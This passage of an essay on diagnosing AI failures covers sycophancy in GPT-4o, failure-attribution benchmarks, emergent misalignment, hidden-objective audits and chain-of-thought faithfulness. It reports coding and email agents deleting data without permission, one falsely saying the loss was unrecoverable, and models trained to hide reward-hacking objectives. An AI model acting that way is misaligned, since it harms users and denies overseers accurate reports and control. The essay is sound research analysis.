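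OpenAI could roll back the update knowing only that the old version behaved better. But a rollback also discards whatever the update improved, which in this case was meant to include better use of memory and fresher data. It also requires a recent version without the fault. The goblins had built up over several models, so removing them with a rollback would have discarded months of other progress.

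OpenAI's tests had given little warning. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that this one felt slightly off. They had no measurement or theory of the fault, but they had a good sense of how the model ought to behave. OpenAI released the model anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considers it the biggest mistake of the affair in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's.

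*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later OpenAI gave a fuller account, which it still described as an early assessment. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

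Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while one proposed addition scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher and another scores it 1 point higher. With either addition alone, the candid answer still scores higher overall, by 0.5 points or 1 point. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher, and training pushes the model towards it. A developer who tests the additions separately will approve both. Testing them together would expose the problem only if one of the tests measures flattery.

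OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests and treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. Most of these changes improve measurement, and they don't depend on the diagnosis being right. A good sycophancy test should catch another update like this one whatever causes it. The diagnosis also gives OpenAI a reason to suspect that any new reward based on what users like might cause faults, including ones nobody has a test for yet.

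### When an agent misreports the damage

OpenAI could examine a huge number of conversations, but someone whose AI agent has just broken something may have little to go on at first except the agent's own account. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a case that Fortune had reported. In 2025 an entrepreneur named Lemkin was building software with Replit's coding agent and had written his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and created 4,000 fake user records. When Lemkin asked whether he could recover the data, the agent falsely told him he couldn't.

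If Lemkin had believed the agent's claim that the data couldn't be restored, he might have given up on records he could still recover. He could test that claim by trying to recover them. It would have been much harder to check anything the agent said about why it had deleted them. One anecdote can't establish how often agents give false accounts, but it is a good reason to check the damage independently before acting on an agent's report.

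The cause matters more in another case Huang describes. Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting messages in bulk and carried on when she sent it stop commands from her phone. She stopped it by terminating the process, which she could do without knowing the cause. According to Huang, the agent's memory system had dropped her instruction. If so, removing the agent's permission to delete email would prevent a repeat, but wording the instruction more forcefully would not, because the agent could lose the new wording in the same way.

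### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Agents usually leave a long transcript of their messages, actions and tool results. Developers would like a model to read it and find the mistake, a task researchers call failure attribution. In an example from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents planning a trip recorded nightly lodging prices as the price for two nights. The agents later corrected a different error in the budget but not this one. A correct diagnosis names the step that first recorded the wrong price, not the many later steps that repeated it.

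Models have been poor at tracing a failure to the step that caused it. Who&When, an early benchmark from 2025, has 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the benchmark's original results as 25.5 per cent of steps correct on one part and 8.8 per cent on the other. Finding the right agent is easier. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given each whole transcript from the harder part, named the right agent 60 per cent of the time but the right step only 7 per cent. Newer methods do better. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how decisions, messages and tool outputs depend on one another, got 46.0 and 29.1 per cent of steps correct on the two parts.

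Faults remain much harder to trace in long runs. The 1,140 runs in *LongRCA Bench* average 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the original mistake. Using the same model, five existing methods found the right step in 30 to 36 per cent of the Who&When runs but in only 3 to 13 per cent of the LongRCA Bench runs. Zhang and colleagues' own method reached 24.1 per cent. The two benchmarks cover different kinds of task, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

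Faults are easier to trace with more information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded everything each agent received as well as what it wrote. Their main method found the right step 30 per cent of the time with the full record and 17 per cent with the agents' outputs alone. Re-running the system from a suspected step, to see what would have happened otherwise, raised the figure to 33 per cent. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether models could tell if a failure in a coding run was the agent's fault or had another cause, such as a defective task. The best set-up, which let the model run code and tests, agreed with human judgments almost as well as people agreed with each other. Weaker models too often blamed the task. Developers debug ordinary software in much the same way, forming a suspicion from the logs and then checking it with experiments.

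### Whether there is one right answer

Human experts often disagree about where a run went wrong. When two people annotated the same run for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose exactly the same step 40 per cent of the time, and in 38 per cent of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another may think writing code was a reasonable start and blame a later step. When models in that study were asked for several diagnoses of each run, their answers covered many of the experts' different views. The paper attributes the low scores reported elsewhere mainly to benchmarks that accept only one answer. Such scores probably do understate what models can do, but a developer with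 several plausible causes still has to find out which repair works.

Some failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif studied 596 failed runs by customer-service agents, for which they could replay the changes to a database. After each change, they checked whether the correct actions could still complete the task. Only 66 runs, or 11 per cent, contained a change that made success impossible. In the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still achievable. By convention, such a run is labelled at the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. On their data, a rule that always picks the final step is therefore right 67 to 96 per cent of the time, without using any information from the run. When replay can confirm the decisive step, the same rule does little better than chance.

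High scores can mislead in other ways. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, which were made by replaying part of a successful run and then injecting an error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game. In one, the agent declares a book ready to be put away before finding it, a mistake recognisable only from earlier steps. Yet a simple classifier that used only the word counts of each step, without comparing it to other steps, picked the faulty step in all 311 runs. The injected errors were evidently worded differently from the agent's normal writing. The agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error in all but one run.

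Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two small models on the correct answers. The models scored at least 99.7 per cent, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. But when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the smaller model lost 98 to 99 points and the larger one 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which hadn't been trained on these answers, lost 4 and 9 points. The fine-tuned models had learned to find where the reasoning stopped, much as the neural network for pneumonia had probably learned that asthma meant low risk. A developer who chose a diagnostic tool by its score on this benchmark would have picked one that fails on ordinary transcripts.

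### Whether written diagnoses improve the next attempt

A diagnosis can be useful even if it doesn't name the exact step that failed, as long as it leads to a better repair. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) compares reinforcement learning, which uses only scores, with a method that writes diagnoses. The method, also called GEPA, improves an AI system's prompts without changing its parameters. In each round, GEPA runs the system on a few training tasks and collects the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler error. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts. If the score on those tasks improves, GEPA keeps the new prompt and tests it on a larger set.

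With reinforcement learning, a program that fails to compile might receive a reward of 0 and nothing else. With GEPA, the model that rewrites the prompt can also read which line failed and why. A comparison of GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, tested Qwen3 8B, an openly available model, on six kinds of task. GRPO had 24,000 attempts at each kind, while GEPA had between about 1,800 and 7,100.

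| Score on new test items | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Delegating work without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
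| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA won on five of the six tasks, although two of its leads were small, and GRPO won clearly on competition mathematics. GEPA edits prompts while GRPO adjusts parameters, and GEPA also receives more information about each failure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either difference. It is still good evidence that a developer can learn more from a detailed record of a failure than from a single number, but weaker evidence that the diagnoses were correct.

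GEPA also depends heavily on scores, which the program uses to choose which rewritten prompts to keep and build on. It keeps any prompt that does best on at least one task, even if another has a higher average, and usually builds on those that do best on many. When Agrawal and colleagues had it always build on the prompt with the best average instead, the gain across four kinds of task fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. The language model was still reading transcripts and proposing repairs, so about half the gain came from how the program used the scores. In another experiment, they searched for prompts that lowered performance and found an instruction full of irrelevant trivia that cut GPT-5 Mini's success on competition mathematics from 76 to 10 per cent. As with the automated researchers who corrected alignment failures, the result depended on which outcomes scored well.

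*AgenTracer* (Zhang et al., 2026) provides some further evidence that diagnoses help. Feedback from an 8-billion-parameter model trained to locate errors in agents' transcripts improved the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent. The gain is modest, but it came from systems that other people had built, and it suggests that an imperfect diagnosis can still be useful.

### Reading a run from outside

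In these experiments, the model diagnosing the fault worked from a written record. Even when a model examines its own failed run this way, it is reading text that another model could also read. The lessons can also be more about the task than the model. For example, prompts that GEPA developed entirely with Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a different company's model, by 9 points.

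An outside reader depends on what the agent wrote down. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 were 56 to 59 per cent accurate with the full text-game transcripts, but their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 points when Xu and Gao removed the agent's written reasoning. The injected errors often showed up in that reasoning, so the loss may be smaller for other failures. But if an agent's reasoning leaves out what determined its actions, even a careful reader who relies on it can reach the wrong diagnosis.

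Naagarajan and Streif also tried a method that doesn't rely on the transcript. They recorded an agent's activations during successful runs and measured how far those in a new run departed from the usual pattern. Given one failed and one successful run, this measure ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A language model that read the transcripts scored 43 per cent, partly because a successful conversation and an abandoned one can end with the same polite hand-off to a human. The activation measure's score fell to 62 per cent for failures in which no tool had returned an error. The method doesn't require anyone to interpret the activations. It can help a developer choose which runs to examine, but the developer still has to work out what went wrong.

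## Using explanations of a model's workings to foresee failures

Doctors who read the pneumonia model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of death knew how it would rate the next asthmatic patient. Mechanistic explanations are attractive mainly because they allow such predictions. Test results apply, at best, to requests from the same source as the test, but an explanation of the computation should also apply to requests unlike any the developer has tried. If it does, developers should be able to use it to predict failures that their tests missed.

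To test this claim, researchers have to commit to a prediction before seeing the outcome, on cases that played no part in forming the explanation, and the prediction has to beat one made from behaviour alone. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 show why the comparison matters, since overall they did no better than assuming no change. An explanation of a failure that has already happened doesn't pass this test, however convincing it sounds, because researchers who compare a model that failed with one that didn't will nearly always find some internal difference.

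### A car that stopped for reasons its driver misread

A study of a self-driving car comes close to meeting these conditions. Researchers from MIT and Motional, a driverless taxi developer, published it in *Nature* in September 2026. The car's planner is a neural network that chooses the car's path. The researchers inserted a layer called CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), which turns the planner's internal numbers into scores for concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The planner's last stage uses those scores to choose between possible paths, so the concepts on the driver's display affect the choice. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the layer on 130 million labelled scenes. Tomov (2026), who co-wrote the study and works for Motional, reports in *Inside the Brain of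 a Self-Driving Car* that adding the layer changed driving performance by less than 1 per cent.

In one test the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. This ordinary behavioural test disproved the driver's theory without access to the planner, but it didn't explain why the car stopped. The better theory came from the display, which gave a high score to "approaching stopped vehicle" although there was no such vehicle.

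A less famous incident is stronger evidence because the explanation identified something the driver could change, and changing it had the expected effect. Centrum.cz, a Czech news portal, describes a spot near a passenger pick-up area where the car also stopped repeatedly, this time with a raised score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver repositioned the car relative to the parked cars, the score fell and the car drove on.

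The cyclist is the most worrying case. The car stopped safely each time it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the cyclist concept barely registered on the display. Later analysis found that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and that a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. Published accounts differ on what went wrong. MIT AeroAstro attributes it to a model that was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* is more precise, reporting that the car's perception system did detect the cyclist but nobody had set up the experimental planner to use that information. Tomov's account agrees with The Rundown's.

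A tester who looked only at the car's behaviour would have recorded a series of safe stops. The display gave the driver a reason to be more careful before anyone knew the full cause. But the low score alone could have meant either that the planner was ignoring the cyclist or only that the layer had failed to recognise one, since the layer was comparatively poor at recognising bicycles, according to Centrum.cz. Engineers could also have found the fault by checking the planner's chosen path in a simulation without the emergency brakes. Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it doesn't hold for this incident, because a system outside the planner applied the brakes.

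The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped people predict what the car would do. One online study included nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another analysed responses from 99 people and compared concept explanations with a reasonable behavioural baseline, information about the car's speed and steering. The Rundown reports that explanations improved predictions in the second study, including for surprising events.

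This is good evidence that a faithful explanation can help people foresee what a machine will do. But it comes from one type of planner and a limited set of scenarios, and the drivers needed time to interpret the scores. Nobody has shown that the display prevents crashes. The engineers also chose the concepts in advance, which is feasible for driving but much harder for a language model, because users may ask it about anything.

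### A side effect that surprised researchers

Almost nobody foresaw one well-known failure in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, recommending crimes or saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Before publication, the team asked other researchers to rate a list of possible results, and those researchers found the real ones highly surprising.

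The effect disappeared when the code was secure. It also disappeared when the flawed code was framed as educational, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its summary of the experiment. So bad code alone didn't cause the effect, and the apparent purpose of the answer mattered too.

Testing a model before fine-tuning gives little warning of emergent misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pretraining all became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets, although some had misbehaved much less than others beforehand. A model's size may be a somewhat better guide. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. But other researchers got misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time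 from a model with 14 billion parameters, so any safe size must depend on the data and the training method. The misalignment score can also mislead, because models with the same score on the standard eight questions can misbehave in quite different ways, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

Developers who know about the problem can do a lot about it without an explanation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually master the intended task before they become misaligned. A developer who tests saved copies from different points in training can therefore stop early, which in most cases avoided the misalignment and kept over 90 per cent of the performance on the task. Customers without access to those copies can use a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments to the parameters at each step, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment. Both remedies depend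 on somebody already measuring misalignment on questions unrelated to the training data, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Before 2025, a developer who had fine-tuned a model on code had little reason to ask such questions.

### The persona account

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) then looked for a mechanism. They first showed that the effect extends well beyond code by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones.

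Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen strongly. They then raised the activity of each in the original model to see whether the model would start giving malicious answers, and lowered the most promising ones in the misaligned models to see whether those models would recover. Ten features passed both tests. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters.

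Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including bad ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character than from a good one, so training a model to give bad advice can strengthen the bad character, which makes the character's other behaviour more likely too. This would also explain the educational control, since a teacher who shows a class flawed code isn't behaving badly. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, which further supports the explanation.

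Wang and colleagues have evidence against the rival account that fine-tuning causes broad misalignment only by wearing away the model's safety training. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never received such training. It started with a misalignment score of 7 per cent, from a few narrow faults, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

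The persona account explains a known failure well, but it matters more here whether it helped anyone to foresee one. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, fine-tuned a model on each mixture, and compared two measurements:

| Share of bad examples at which the measure rises | Insecure code | Subtly wrong health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers in the behavioural test | 75% | 25% |
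| Activity of the toxic persona feature | 5% | 5% |

At 5 per cent bad data, the behavioural test still gave a score of zero. A developer watching only that test would have seen no problem, but the feature would have given them a reason to inspect the data. However, both measurements came after fine-tuning, so this was early detection of a change, not a prediction from the data. A score of zero is also a weak baseline, because more answers per question, or an estimate of near misses like the one Jones and colleagues use, might have revealed the drift too.

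In another experiment, more directly relevant to unforeseen failures, they trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored zero on the misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than before, and broader tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The feature had been selected for one kind of misbehaviour but also responded to another. A good explanation should make this kind of generalisation possible, which a list of past failures can't do. This is a single preliminary case, though, and the broader tests detected the misbehaviour without using the feature.

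Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easy because they knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, could grade it automatically, and had test questions that elicited it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without those questions, the toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm were still among the top 100. A person reading the list might well have noticed them. But the researchers don't know whether they could have shown which of the 100 mattered without a test that elicited the problem.

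Developers also did not need the explanation to repair the model. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and fine-tuning on 120 good answers about health reduced them to 0.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

### Predicting what training data will do

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, tried to make the prediction earlier, from the training data alone. The method starts with a description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. A program writes some system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, then collects the model's answers to the same questions under both. The persona vector is the mean activation for answers that show the trait minus the mean for answers that don't, the same difference in means used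 in Wu and colleagues' steering comparison.

To assess a dataset, the researchers compare each training answer with the answer the model would have given by itself. Let a(x, y) be the average activation over answer y to request x, let y′ be the model's own answer, and let v be the persona vector, scaled to length 1. The measure is the average over the dataset of

(a(x, y) − a(x, y′)) · v.

Subtracting the value for the model's own answer matters because some requests lead to high values whatever the answer. Suppose the training answers to a set of requests for crime stories average 3.0 along the "evil" vector, while the model's own stories average 2.8. The difference is only 0.2, so training on them should change little. If a set of bad medical advice averages 1.5 and the model's own advice averages 0.3, the difference is 1.2, which makes the medical set more dangerous to train on even though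 its answers have a lower average than the crime stories.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using datasets that ranged from openly evil answers to mathematics with mistakes. Before any fine-tuning, the measure predicted which datasets would strengthen a trait. After fine-tuning, they also measured how far the model's activations had moved along a persona vector. This shift correlated with how strongly the model now showed the trait, at 0.76 to 0.97. Vectors for a different trait had correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so some of the match reflects a general change for the worse rather than the particular trait.

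They also compared the method with a behavioural baseline of sorts. They ranked real conversations from a public collection by the measure and fine-tuned models on the highest-ranked ones, which strengthened the trait more than randomly chosen conversations did. Then they had another language model remove any conversations that openly showed the trait. The highest-ranked of those that remained still had an effect, so the vectors had picked out conversations whose influence a careful reader would have missed.

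This is the clearest case of an internal measurement predicting a side effect in advance, but the method has two limitations. First, a developer can instead fine-tune a copy of the model on the data and test it, which takes about half an hour for models of this size, judging by the automated researchers' experiments. Persona vectors are therefore most useful for large models and for finding the harmful examples within a dataset. Second, developers must name a trait before they can make a vector for it. Nobody would have thought to make one for goblins, although OpenAI could have used one to check whether the Nerdy reward was making GPT-5.4 more sycophantic.

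A persona vector also explains rather little, because a difference in means doesn't describe how the model computes anything. As in the experiments on where models store facts, the measurement that is useful to a developer may not be the one that best explains the mechanism.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Someone auditing a model for unknown faults has no named fault to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) staged such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models to get high scores. The model learned about the flaws from invented documents, which claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. It also exploited some flaws that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. Finally, they trained it not to admit to this objective.

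Four teams that hadn't been told the objective tried to discover it. The three that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

This result doesn't isolate what internal analysis contributed, though supporters of interpretability often cite it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also probed the model's behaviour and searched its training data, which contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. A team could make considerable progress by reading those documents. The comparison shows that access to both the model and its data helps a great deal, but even that conclusion rests on a small sample, with only one team in the other group.

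*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison using the 56 models mentioned earlier, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It had no access to the training data and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
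| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many generated prompts for the model to write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many generated openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only change how the agent prompts the model, and none of them reads activations. The internal tools helped in some conditions. Five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On the same models, having the agent give the model texts to continue raised it to 86.6 per cent. The internal tools made the agent slightly worse on models with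 the more thorough training against confessing.

Internal evidence can still suggest the right hypothesis. One hidden behaviour was scepticism towards proposals to regulate AI. Using chat alone on one of the models trained on documents, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it found active features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about specific policies, and it succeeded in 8 runs. With generated openings, it succeeded in 15.

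In another case, a model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Unlike the doctors who read the asthma rule, the agent didn't recognise the clue, and it kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tools and agents.

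The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that short, narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. If so, internal tools may do worse on faults that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases. Auditors who used only prompts and answers did much better on models that openly mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79 between audit success and open mention of the bias. Such behavioural audits are therefore least likely to succeed when a model's reasoning leaves out what determined its answer, which is also when tools that examine its internals would be most useful.

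### The dispute over what interpretability is for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for relying on explanations in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares the goal to a medical scan that could find a wide range of problems in a model, including ones nobody had thought of, and says Anthropic wants interpretability to reliably detect most of them by 2027. He considers it unacceptable for people to know so little about systems that may soon be extremely powerful. He also argues that deception is hard to establish from behaviour, because a deceptive model would try to behave well when observed.

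Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) disagree in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that years of work and considerable funding have produced few practical results, and that one promising technique after another has disappointed. They also doubt that the goal makes sense, because a large model may take up terabytes and they see no reason to expect that anyone can compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists forecast storms without following individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would similarly study models from the top down, starting with patterns across many activations that correspond to traits such as honesty.

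The compression argument counts against a complete explanation of a model, but foreseeing a particular failure takes much less. One feature out of 2.1 million, the toxic persona feature, was enough to separate the aligned models from the misaligned ones that Wang and colleagues examined. The top-down approach also looks inside the model, and persona vectors are in its spirit. Both sides would therefore use internal measurements, so they disagree less than the titles suggest. They differ on whether it is worth trying to work out the computation in detail.

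Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took a middle position in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Current methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so an auditor who finds no sign of deception can't rule it out. Better methods would reduce that part but probably not eliminate it. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable either, and would use interpretability as one safeguard among several.

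A second safeguard adds less the more often it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and an internal monitor misses 30 per cent. If the misses are independent, 6 per cent of dangerous models escape both, but if the monitor misses every model that the tests miss, 20 per cent do. Butler and Finelli made the same point about programs written by separate teams. Such overlap is a concern for internal monitors because researchers usually find internal features by studying models whose misbehaviour a test has already revealed. The cheating model that scored zero on Wang and colleagues' test suggests that the overlap isn't complete.

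By then Nanda's team had become less confident in sparse autoencoders. In early 2025 it reported that a simple classifier trained on activations recognised harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, and it moved effort away from autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, proposed judging research by whether it helps with a concrete task, and trying the simplest method first. On this view, researchers don't need to analyse a network's internals if reading the model's written reasoning answers their question. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that detailed understanding is still worth pursuing, because people who know why something works can better predict when it will stop working. A method chosen for its results on today's models may not work on later ones.

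The evidence from 2026 mostly favours the pragmatists. AuditBench made the kind of comparison they asked for, and prompting performed best. The driving study also supports them in one respect, since it judged explanations by whether people made better predictions. But Gao's argument is about future systems that differ from present ones, so a benchmark of present models can't settle it. Amodei's target also went further than anything these experiments tested. In AuditBench, researchers had planted every fault and knew when the agent had found it, whereas a developer who scans a new model and finds nothing has no list of known faults to check that result against.

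## How far models can explain and predict their own decisions

A developer can also ask a model why it acted as it did. This takes one more request and no special tools, and the model answers in plain language. But a plausible reason may have had no part in the decision, and a developer who acts on it may change something that didn't cause the behaviour.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

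In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) put worked examples before multiple-choice questions and arranged the options so that the right answer in every example was A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported A without mentioning the pattern.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on models that write out a chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, so reading the reasoning would usually not have revealed the hint's influence.

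Some researchers objected in 2026 that an explanation can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. Suppose a colleague suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, who finds that the symptoms fit and records them as the grounds for it. The notes leave out the colleague, but everything in them may be true, and the doctor might have rejected the suggestion if the symptoms had been different. A model could likewise start from a hint and then find good reasons for the answer. The objection is fair as far as it goes, because the hint study counted omissions, not false statements. But someone reading the notes still couldn't tell that a different suggestion might have led to a different diagnosis, and a developer needs to know when a model can be swayed in this way.

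Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise a more practical problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Hint tests work only when hints sway the model, and hints sway newer models less often, so researchers have fewer cases to examine. Anthropic admitted when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no good dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

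Mayne and colleagues therefore looked at what explanations reveal rather than what they leave out. If an explanation includes the considerations that led to a model's answer, reading it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

The questions come from seven public datasets. Six contain records about people and ask for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. The seventh contains moral dilemmas for driverless cars. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, is then given a similar question and predicts how the first model will answer it. For the six sets of records, the similar question is another real record that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The predictor makes one prediction from the original question and answer alone, and another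 with the explanation included.

Let a₀ be the share of correct guesses without the explanation and a₁ the share with it. Mayne and colleagues call their measure the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

The denominator is the share of guesses that were wrong without explanations. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, a net reduction in errors of 30 per cent. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 would give a gain of 0.90, because only 10 per cent of the guesses were wrong without explanations. A negative gain means that the predictor did worse with the explanations than without them.

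Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The last column of this selection gives the share of cases in which all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | All five predictors wrong |
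|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models explain themselves badly, but above a modest size there is no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, with only 4 billion parameters, had the highest gain. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer helped slightly, but it made no difference for GPT-5.2.

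These gains partly reflect the weakness of the predictors. When the model had given the same answer to both questions, predictors without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time. Explanations cut this to between 12 and 20 per cent. The two best predictors gained only about 5 percentage points from the explanations, while the other three gained 11 to 12. A developer who already knows a model well would probably learn less from its explanations than these averages suggest.

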